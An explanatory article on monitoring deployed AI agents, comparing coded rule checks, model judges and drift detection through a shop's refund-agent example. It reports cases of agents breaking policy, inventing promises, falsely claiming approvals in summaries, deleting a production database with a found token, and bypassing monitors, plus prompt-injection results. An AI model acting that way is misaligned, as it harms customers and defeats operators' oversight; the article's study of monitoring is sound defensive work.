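# Rule violations, judged failures and drift in deployed AI models: matching the response to the evidence

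## Three kinds of evidence that a deployed model has gone wrong

A deployed AI model is one in use outside the laboratory, where it answers customers and sometimes moves money. Developers test models before deployment, but no test covers everything users will ask, and a language model can respond differently to the same request. So operators keep monitoring the model after release. Code may detect that the model broke a rule. A second model, used to grade the first one's output, may score that output as a failure. Or a long run of outputs may show that the model no longer behaves as it used to.

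The next step is much less settled. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held workshops on monitoring with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports one complaint from those workshops, that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. An obvious proposal is to base the response on the kind of evidence, with one response for broken rules, another for poor grades and another for slow change. Whether that would work depends on how each kind of evidence comes about.

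### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to deal with customers. The model is an agent, meaning that it can act by calling tools, which are functions that look up an order, read the returns policy or pay a refund. It may refund up to $100 on its own but needs a manager's approval for anything larger. This set-up is ordinary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample test for a similar agent. In that test, code checks that the refund is at most $100, and a grading model assesses whether the agent explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up.

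The harness surrounds the model and consists of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, the memory and the settings. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. This matters for diagnosis because the agent's behaviour can change when nobody has touched the model, for example if someone rewrites a line of the prompt or a tool starts returning order dates in another format.

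In March the agent pays a customer $140 with no approval on file. This is a rule violation, meaning an action or output that breaks a condition code can check, with the same verdict every time on the same record. A single entry in the payment log is enough to establish it. Code compares the $140 with the $100 limit, looks for an approval and finds none. The check takes a fraction of a second, so it can run before the payment goes out. The result is certain only if the record contains the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper but break company policy, because the deciding fact, perhaps about the customer or an earlier step, never appears in the agent's context. A check that reads only that context will also miss these violations.

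The same week, a customer with a broken coffee machine asks what to do. The agent suggests waiting for a spare part and does not mention that her refund window closes before the part arrives. Every sentence in the reply is true, and it would be hard to write a coded rule that catches the problem. A model judge, which is a language model or classifier that grades another model's outputs, reads the conversation and marks the advice as misleading. This is a judged shortfall, an output that a model judge scores as failing a standard, with some chance that the judge is wrong. The verdict arrives in seconds, but a single verdict is weak evidence, and the judge may not repeat it on a second reading. A person has to read the transcript to confirm it, which could take an hour or have to wait until Monday.

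Meanwhile, the share of refund requests the agent grants has risen from 60 per cent at the start of March to 72 per cent eight weeks later. All the additional refunds are under $100, and a manager who reviewed any one of them would find the decision defensible. This is distributional drift, a change over time in the pattern of a system's behaviour that is visible across many outputs but often not in any single one. The evidence here is the comparison between March and May, since no single case could establish the drift.

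That comparison takes time because the weekly figure also varies by chance. If the shop handles 350 independent requests a week, chance alone typically moves the figure by about 2.6 percentage points in either direction (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 350). A rise of 1.5 points a week is therefore hard to distinguish from chance until around the fourth or fifth week. Control charts are designed to detect such changes by plotting a quantity against limits for chance variation. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as moving from asking whether an answer is good to asking whether the system's behaviour has changed. Detecting a change doesn't identify its source. The possible sources Xie lists include the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the prompts that users send. The shop may also have sold a bad batch of kettles, in which case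 more customers deserve refunds and the agent is working correctly.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false alarm is a signal when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a fault that raises no signal. Monitors produce both, in very different proportions. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured them on a simulated refund desk. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi then made 300 faulty ones by altering correct runs one step at a time, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund or adding an invented promise at the end of the reply.

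A checker with eight coded rules raised no false alarms on the correct runs. It caught every fault of four types but missed every fault of the other two, including the invented promise, because none of its rules covered those types.

A model judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61 per cent of the faulty runs and 33 per cent of the correct ones. The proportion of its flags that are right depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are faulty. If 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a fault, the judge flags about 31 of those 50 and about 314 of the 950 sound ones, so roughly 9 per cent of its flags are right. An operator who suspended the agent at each flag would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, and more often if faults were rarer.

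The same model did far better when it could see every step and was told to check each one. It caught 86 per cent of the faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. But with so small a sample, a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent would also fit the result. At that rate, with the same 5 per cent of faulty cases, only 55 per cent of flags would be right. The improved judge also caught just 9 of the 50 invented promises, which is the most relevant result for a shop worried about misleading advice. Mohammadi used artificial faults and a small open model from an older generation, so a stronger judge may well have much better rates, but the same calculation applies to it.

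Drift alarms also need a baseline, the record of past behaviour against which later behaviour is compared. If the shop kept no figures from March, nobody can say in May that the agent has changed. Baselines are often missing. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. A tighter threshold shortens the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm that reports it, but produces more false alarms in ordinary weeks. The baseline behaviour may also have been poor. If the agent was turning away valid claims in March, the rise to 72 per cent is an improvement.

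### One fault can leave all three kinds of evidence

Rule violation, judged shortfall and drift are kinds of evidence. They don't correspond to separate kinds of fault, each with its own sort of cause.

Even one conversation can contain a mixture of evidence. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a simulated airline agent that offered to cancel a ticket the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, and to add a $100 travel certificate. It also stated a restriction on travel insurance that was not in the policy. The customer accepted the offer, but the agent never carried out the cancellation. The benchmark gave the episode full marks because it checked only the final state of the database, which contained no improper changes.

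*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that run on a user's own device and approve or withhold irreversible actions. Each model worked through a queue of ten requests, and the seventh was always one it should withhold. Only the third request varied, and it was either an ordinary request or a look-alike of the seventh. In the refund task, one of three, the look-alike was a refund above the approval limit that the model was right to pay because a manager had approved it. Across the three tasks, the most affected model wrongly released the seventh item in 84 of 1,536 episodes after an ordinary request and in 813 of 1,536 after a look-alike. The effect appeared in all 13 models, though it was tiny in a few of them.

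If the worst of those models worked in the shop, a code check would accurately report each wrongful payment. An auditor who traced the session backwards would find no earlier mistake, because the earlier approval was correct. Some of the models later wrote closing summaries in which they falsely stated that the forbidden item had proper clearance, which a model judge might flag. If manager-approved refunds became more common over two months, wrongful payments would presumably rise too, and a chart would show drift even though nobody had altered the model. All of this would come from the habit of copying an earlier decision instead of reading the current item's status.

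### What an operator can do

Interventions range from those that change nothing to those that alter the model itself. Containment stops or limits harm immediately, while correction changes the model, the harness or a rule to try to remove the cause.

| Intervention, in order of reach | For the refund agent | Containment or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record the $140 payment for later reading | Neither |
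| Block one action | Stop the payment before money moves | Containment |
| Hold for human review | Keep the payment or reply back until a person approves it | Containment |
| Retry with a correction | Return the reply to the model with the reason it failed | Containment; repairs one output |
| Restrict a feature | Switch off refunds and leave order tracking on | Containment |
| Roll back | Restore the version that ran in March | Containment; also correction if a later change caused the fault |
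| Change a prompt or rule | Rewrite the refund instructions or add a check | Correction |
| Retrain | Adjust the model itself on new examples | Correction |

Only code can reliably block a forbidden action. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading model, broke a refund rule in its instructions that allowed payment only to the original method or a gift card. With a coded check in place, the agent refused the customer's PayPal request and passed the case to a person. The check is needed even when agents usually behave well. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with a $1,200 over-limit request, in which one team of agents acted correctly in 57 of 60 trials, but nothing in the software would have stopped the payment if they had tried to make it. A model may also grant a request it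 has refused if the request is repeated. When Tian and colleagues sent the same refused request ten times, each in a fresh session, the worst-affected model released the item at least once in about three of every four cases.

Human review has limits besides slowness. The customer-service study behind the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* found that people preserved service quality when they took over chats that were beyond the AI agent's technical ability, but could fail to do so when the customer was already angry.

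Containment and correction can follow each other quickly. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes how Who Gives A Crap, a toilet-paper company, sent a customer an email in which a typing error more than doubled the price of her subscription. When she queried it, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price. The company immediately shut the agent down and sent her the right price, then found the root cause and dealt with it. At the supermarket chain Woolworths, a chatbot began to mention its "mother" to customers after the company tried to make it more personable. Woolworths reversed the change, which both contained and corrected the problem because the change had caused it.

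A block on over-limit refunds stops every wrongful payment but doesn't change the model's tendency to attempt them. Tian and colleagues removed at least 87 per cent of the effect in each model they tested by changing the harness to write every item's status beside it. They brought the models close to perfect by retraining them.

### Evidence, or stakes and cause?

There is a fair case for letting the kind of evidence determine the response. A rule violation can be detected with certainty and in time to block it, so blocking it automatically does little harm. A verdict that is right one time in eleven is a poor reason to interrupt anyone. A trend has no single action to block, so the response is to look at the prompt, the model or the customers. Published schemes that separate hard requirements from soft ones use similar reasoning.

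The kind of evidence doesn't indicate how much is at stake. A $101 refund is certainly a violation, but it hardly matters. Even a doubtful verdict that the agent has given dangerous advice about a leaking gas heater would justify holding the reply immediately. Who Gives A Crap took its whole agent offline over one misleading answer, although there was no trend and the agent had broken no rule set in code. That seems reasonable, since other customers might have received the same answer.

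Reversibility matters as well, because evidence that arrives after the harm comes too late if the harm cannot be undone. A shop can often recover an overpayment. But in April 2026 a coding agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS hit a credentials problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the company's production database along with its backups. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules.

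The cause of a failure determines what a correction has to change, but none of the three kinds of evidence identifies the cause on its own. The operator usually learns it last, sometimes weeks after the signal, and may have to guess at severity in the meantime. But the operator knows the kind of evidence as soon as the signal arrives. The kind of evidence could therefore be a sensible guide to the first response and a bad guide to later ones, or it could add nothing once the operator has even a rough idea of the stakes.

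## Rule checks: what code can establish from a single action

Code can stop the refund agent's $140 payment only if it runs before the money leaves. Every tool call has to pass through a program between the agent and its tools. Engineers call this program a runtime monitor, or a gate if it only allows or blocks calls. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, regard the timing of the check as the most consequential decision in building a monitor. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards can raise an alert but can't prevent the action. A shop that rents its agent from another company may receive only logs, in which case it can only check actions after they happen.

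### How a check runs

An agent proposes a tool call, such as a refund of $140 on order 5521. The proposal consists of typed fields for the tool name, order number and amount, none of which needs interpretation.

The monitor then checks the history, such as whether a manager has approved this refund and how much the agent has already paid out in this session. The source of these facts matters. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into gates, accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's own statement that a manager has approved the refund doesn't count as an approval. The monitor doesn't have to reread the whole session at every step because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, a few running values (approved or not, number of steps, most sensitive data touched) are enough for most rules.

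Finally, the monitor evaluates the condition and allows, rejects or holds the call. *Agentao* (2026), a software framework for running agents, uses the names allow, deny and prompt for these outcomes, where "prompt" means asking for confirmation first. If the monitor rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent usually receives a message with the reason and can try something else.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the monitor crashes. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) let the call through, so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate work. Kaptein and colleagues accept only the opposite default, blocking everything, wherever the law requires the guarantee. A shop could reasonably use both defaults, blocking refunds while the monitor is down but still allowing order tracking.

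### Two rules for the refund agent

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a monitor called ContrAgent, which can check single calls and also the order of calls. Its rules use linear temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. G means "at every step", F means "at this step or some later one", and X means "at the next step". In this notation the shop's refund limit is:

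`G (refund → (amount ≤ 100 or approved))`

Suppose an agent may call the refund tool only if the amount is at most $100 or a manager's approval is already on file. Calling it for a $140 refund with no approval on file breaks this rule, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation, even an approval that arrives five minutes afterwards.

A rule that every refund must be followed by a confirmation to the customer covers a sequence:

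`G (refund → F confirm)`

A rule in ContrAgent can also carry an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for example that the service storing approvals returns valid records. The monitor gives each rule one of three verdicts. FAIL means that the agent has broken the rule and no continuation of the session could repair it. IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good, so the agent is not to blame. ACTIVE covers everything else. Suppose that the refund limit carries the assumption about approvals and the confirmation rule carries none:

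| Situation | Refund limit | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays $60, no confirmation yet | ACTIVE | ACTIVE (confirmation pending) |
| Agent pays $60, then confirms | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Agent proposes $140 without approval | FAIL, before payment | ACTIVE |
| Approval service returns an invalid record | IDLE | ACTIVE |
| Session ends after a $60 refund, no confirmation | ACTIVE | FAIL |

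ACTIVE is a weak verdict because it covers both a duty the agent has met and one it hasn't yet met. More importantly for choosing a response, no monitor can block a breach of the confirmation rule as written, because the breach is a failure to act and the agent may still act while the session is open. ContrAgent reminds the agent of pending duties at the end of the session and records FAIL if it still doesn't act, but by then the customer has the money and no confirmation.

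An operator who wants to enforce the rule earlier can tighten it to `G (refund → X confirm)`, which requires the agent's next action after a refund to be the confirmation. The monitor can then reject any other action. But this also stops the agent from looking up the customer's email address between issuing the refund and confirming it, so the tighter rule may block legitimate work. The looser formula allows two refunds followed by a single confirmation, which the shop probably didn't intend. To catch this, the monitor needs to count refunds and confirmations or match them by order number.

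### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in seven domains such as banking and hotels. Each task has a written procedure and a label showing whether the procedure permits the customer's request. They ran 40 tasks per domain three times, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. They compared ContrAgent with an agent that had no procedure, an agent with the procedure in its prompt, and an agent with a second model judging each of its calls against the procedure.

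| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judging model stopped as many forbidden tasks as the coded rules did, but three quarters of the permitted tasks also failed. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the agent, the prompted procedure stopped only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98 per cent.

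These conditions are favourable because a language model drafted the rules from the same procedures that defined the right answers, and people inspected the rules before use. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work. When replayed over 5,435 recorded runs in which 23 models had done something forbidden, the rules caught 75 per cent of the runs. Correcting the most influential data field would have raised that by only 0.3 percentage points, so the monitor had read its fields correctly and the misses came from violations that no rule in the library covered.

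Results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in emails and other tool outputs, show a similar limit. Over recorded runs from 22 models, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent, with false blocks at 0.8 per cent. Of the attacks that got through, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted a certain sentence in the agent's reply. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour that people had labelled safe or unsafe, the rules found 87 per cent of the unsafe records, and 97 per cent of their flags were correct. In the unsafe records they missed, recognising the problem depended on understanding what a text meant.

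In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Claude 3.7, an early-2025 model, completed between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. Nearly all of this is due to one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97 to 99 per cent of its otherwise successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed on all four attempts with no violations rises from zero to 59, 26 and 19 per cent across the domains. An operator who suspended an agent at every certain violation would have suspended this one almost immediately for breaking a formatting rule.

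### Why one violation can be enough for a block

A rule check on one payment has no sampling error, which is the error that comes from judging many cases by looking at a few. The verdict applies only to that payment, and repeating the check can't change it, so waiting for more data gains nothing. Kaptein and colleagues insist on deterministic checks so that an auditor can rerun a decision later and get the same result, which makes the audit log worth keeping.

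The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a check in code. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78 per cent of the failures they observed left a wrong entry in the database and produced no error message. They added four gates, which checked, among other things, whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though the margin of error on that gain extends almost to zero.

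Blocking an action can help an agent finish its work, because the agent learns of the mistake while it can still try something else. In one task, the customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so in at most one. Blocks don't always help, however. In another task, the agent kept proposing the forbidden change and failed all five times.

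All of this supports stopping the one action. Removing the agent's ability to issue refunds, or retraining the model, would require evidence about how often it attempts such payments and why.

### Where the certainty ends

A check can give the same result every time and still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by comparing each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate had blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The gate for baggage charges had blocked 42, but the agent should have made 40 of those calls, and the gate would wrongly block the same 40 on every rerun. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based monitor, notes that a deterministic check still produces a wrong decision when a rule is wrong or an exception is missing.

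An operator can test a new rule with little effort by running it for some weeks in a mode that logs verdicts and blocks nothing, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend. Someone can then read the flagged calls and see whether the rule is too broad. Finding violations that the rule misses requires sampling the calls it didn't flag, which is slower and which I suspect operators often skip.

The action may also bypass the monitor. An agent that can write and run code might contact the payment service directly, so that the call never reaches the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat complete coverage as an assumption that engineers have to make true by other means, such as running the agent's code in a sealed environment.

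Sometimes a monitor can't tell that an action will break a limit until the action has finished. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets budgets for agents in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. Cooperative enforcement shows the agent how much of its budget remains and relies on it to economise. Structural enforcement uses an outside monitor that adds up token use after each action and halts the agent once the budget is gone, whatever the agent does. But the provider reports a call's token use only when the call has finished, so one large call can overshoot the budget. In a test on 50 research topics, the monitor halted a runaway agent that had used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000.

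Halting an agent late is still very useful. Ye and Tan describe two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. In their own test on 70 programming problems, limits cut average token use by 90 per cent, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The limited agents also saw their remaining budget in the prompt, so the test can't separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of seeing the budget.

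Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. The limit above would let the refund agent pay the $140 as two refunds of $70. A limit on the session's total would prevent this within one session, but to catch refunds split across sessions, the monitor needs a record for each customer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes this approach further. Its example is a travel agent with a budget of €2,000, including fees, and no limit on any single booking. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that each payment will keep the total within the budget, and a small program checks the proof before the payment goes through.

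The problem is harder when several agents are involved. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads a deal file and then asks a trading agent for help. Neither agent breaks its own rules, but the answer can combine information that the firm must keep apart. Only a ledger shared by all agents could reveal this. In the software the paper describes, the shared ledger updates with a short delay and can miss violations when many agents work at once.

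A ledger would not help with the drift in the shop's refunds, because the shop has no rule about what share of refund requests the agent may grant.

### Requirements that resist being written as rules

Legal theorists have long asked when lawmakers should write a precise rule and when a general standard such as "take reasonable care" is enough. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. A shop's refund limit is worth writing as a rule because the shop writes it once and applies it hundreds of times a week.

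Kaplow separates this question from how complex a law is, and the same distinction applies to agents. A returns policy with a dozen exceptions is tedious to code, but it is still a rule. In Xiao and colleagues' SOPBench tests, tasks had up to 17 constraints. On permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent completed 18 per cent when it had the procedure in its prompt and all of them when it used ContrAgent.

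A requirement is hard to code when nobody can settle its content in advance. Reddy and colleagues limit their gates to rules that code can decide from the current records and the proposed call, excluding anything that needs legal interpretation or human judgement. "Don't mislead customers" is a standard in Kaplow's sense. After the case of the broken coffee machine, the shop could add a rule that the agent must state the refund deadline whenever it suggests waiting for a part. That rule would catch the same mistake next time but miss every other way of misleading someone. A broader rule, to state the deadline in every reply, would burden customers who only want to know where their parcel is.

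Code can check a standard that has no formula if a model first applies the standard and records a rating or label. In the travel example of Ciliberto and colleagues, the family wants suitable hotels. The parties agree beforehand on a model and prompt to rate each hotel once, and code then checks that the recorded rating is at least 7 out of 10. *ActGov* (2026) similarly uses a language model to fill in certain fields, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted message, and applies fixed rules to the result. In both systems the final comparison is exact, but the model's rating or label may be wrong. A log entry that records only "rule violated" omits this dependence on a model's judgement. When deciding how to respond, such an entry should be treated as a judged failure.

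### No violations yet, and violations as a rate

A shop that tests its agent on 10,000 independent simulated conversations and finds no violations can't conclude that the true rate is zero. If p is the true share of conversations with a violation, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) to the power 10,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03 per cent, which makes 0.03 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate. For any large number of clean runs n, the limit is about 3/n. At a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.03 per cent would mean 300 conversations with a violation each day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about three million clean runs.

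In some respects, even that calculation makes the test look stronger than it is. It counts every conversation, though the agent can break the refund limit only when a refund is in question. If 500 of the 10,000 conversations involved a refund, the upper limit on the violation rate for those conversations is 0.6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the rules catch every violation. If they catch only three quarters, as ContrAgent's did on the recorded runs, 300 violations a day becomes 400. Finally, it assumes that the simulated customers resemble the real ones, which no formula can guarantee.

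Code can also count the violations that occur. In the test of GPT-5.2 by Reddy and colleagues, at least one gate blocked a call in 43 of 250 runs, or 17 per cent. Each block rested on a fixed check of one call. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 22 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 250 runs were five attempts at each of 50 tasks, and all the blocks fell in 18 of those tasks. Some blocks were also mistaken, as the audit of the baggage gate showed. If the same test gave 20 per cent after a model update, the operator would have no good reason to think the update had made the agent worse. A different mix of tasks could move the rate by more than three percentage points with no change to the model.

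## Model judges: how much one failing verdict proves

The shop has a model judge read what its agent writes to customers, because no coded rule will catch every misleading reply. Unlike a coded check, a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, depending on how its instructions are worded, how much of the conversation it sees and, in part, chance.

### From transcript to verdict

The judge receives a transcript and a rubric, a list of written criteria such as "the agent mentions any deadline that affects the customer's choice". It returns a score for each criterion, often with a sentence of explanation. If scores run from 1 to 5, the shop has to choose the threshold below which a reply fails. A higher threshold catches more bad replies but also fails more good ones. Two shops that choose different thresholds could use the same judge and get different verdicts on the same reply.

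*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) combines rubrics with coded checks and passes a run only if it satisfies both. If the judge reaches no conclusion, the verdict is "indeterminate". Song counts this as a failure under a safety rule but leaves it out of the total under a quality rule, so the reported failure rate depends partly on the kind of rule.

A judge's final verdict may not reflect everything it observed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used generated conversations to test an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 125 of 220 conversations, it also wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The rubric had no category for such faults, and the judge recorded 113 of them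 under brand voice. In one type of test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge recorded this under brand voice too.

The final verdict did not depend on the scores or notes. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a coded assertion, so all 220 conversations passed. Human review confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 passing conversations. Most of the problem came from the rubric and from leaving the scores and notes out of the verdict, and a better judge would not have fixed either.

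### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. To measure both, people label a set of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the operator then compares their labels with the verdicts.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review at Nature-family journals, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 calibration pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87 per cent) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 97 per cent). Because there were so few pairs, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 93 per cent, and the true specificity from 91 to 99 per cent.

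Even 70 examples of a rare failure are hard to collect. If one reply in 1,000 is misleading, people would have to read about 70,000 randomly chosen replies to find 70 misleading ones. Operators can instead collect failures from complaints or write artificial ones, but those may be easier for the judge to detect than the failures it will be used to check for.

Human labels contain mistakes too. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same 80 conversations and agreed in 72 cases on whether there was a defect. Their kappa was 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One annotator found 15 defects and the other found 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. Song has at least two experts label a sample independently and treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the rule is ambiguous.

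Published accuracy figures vary widely with the judge and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports kappas on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Three Anthropic judges averaged 0.77, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.88. Three OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 averaged 0.47. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three newer judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These averaged 92 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, but only 71 per cent on a set of safety comparisons. The shop would therefore have to measure its judge on its own customers' conversations.

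### One failure in a thousand

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is misleading and that the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. In 100,000 replies, the expected counts are:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.09 per cent of replies, and only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8 per cent, are right. In the earlier calculation, about the same share of flags was right for Mohammadi's judge on the simulated refund desk. That judge was much weaker, but one conversation in 20 contained a fault, and failures here are 50 times rarer.

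Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the judge reads a reply, the odds that it is misleading are 1 to 999. A flag is 90 times as likely on a misleading reply as on a sound one (0.90 divided by 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 90. They become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

A second judge of the same quality could multiply the odds by 90 again. It would flag 81 of the 90 misleading replies and about 10 of the 999 sound ones, so about 89 per cent of the replies flagged by both judges would be misleading. But requiring both flags would mean the shop misses more failures, catching 81 instead of the 90 that one judge catches.

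This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that one judge wrongly flagging a sound reply doesn't make the other more likely to do the same. But a feature that leads one judge to flag a sound reply, such as an unusual returns policy, may well lead another to flag it too.

### Two models, the same mistakes

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the independence assumption on working agents, not judges, over 18,000 missions. Each mission was a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a customer against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to another, and code scored both. The missions fell into three groups of 6,000, each with a different model running the second agent.

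In one group, both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small 24B. The first agent failed 39.4 per cent of missions and the second failed 37.2 per cent. Both failed together on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures had been independent. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent expected under independence. When the second agent ran a model from another company, both agents still failed on 79 per cent of the missions that at least one of them failed.

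The handoff could explain some of this, since an agent that receives bad work may fail because of it. But in a smaller test, two copies of Mistral Small worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output, and their failures still overlapped by 83 to 85 per cent. Using a different model reduced the association in every set-up, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference.

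The experiment is a good reason not to assume that two copies of one model err independently when they grade replies. But the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to judges. Grading a reply is a different task from processing a refund, and the refund agents failed more than a third of the time, while the judge in the example wrongly flags one sound reply in 100. An operator who wants to count both verdicts has to measure how often the judges make the same mistakes.

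Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly model judges' errors correlate. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the judges always err on the same items. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, built from five small models that anyone can download, and 0.07 between the three leading judges and the open-weight ones.

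The shop can use these correlations to estimate how much a second judge's flag could add to the evidence of a failure. If two judges each wrongly flag 1 per cent of sound replies, the chance that both flag the same sound reply is `0.01² + c × 0.01 × 0.99`, where c is the correlation. A similar formula gives the chance that both miss the same failure.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Similar to | Double flags that are right |
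|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent judges | 89% |
| 0.07 | A leading judge and an open-weight one | 51% |
| 0.21 | Open-weight judges | 28% |
| 0.56 | Leading judges from three companies | 13% |
| 1 | The same judge counted twice | 8% |

The table is only an illustration. It assumes that both judges have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, which the open-weight judges in the study would be unlikely to reach. It also assumes that the correlations found when judges compared two replies also hold when they flag single replies. Still, when false flags are rare, independent judges would almost never both wrongly flag the same reply, so even a modest tendency to share errors accounts for most false double flags.

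Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

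The effective number of independent votes is `n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)`. With nine judges (n) and an average correlation of 0.39 (c), this is about 2.2, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Kohli tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Many of those judges are now old, and newer ones make fewer errors, but the results of Hossain and colleagues give little reason to think the remaining errors have become more independent.

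A person or a check that uses different information would probably be more useful to the shop than another model reading the same transcript. For example, code could compare the spare part's delivery date with the customer's refund deadline, and it would not repeat the judge's misreading of the conversation.

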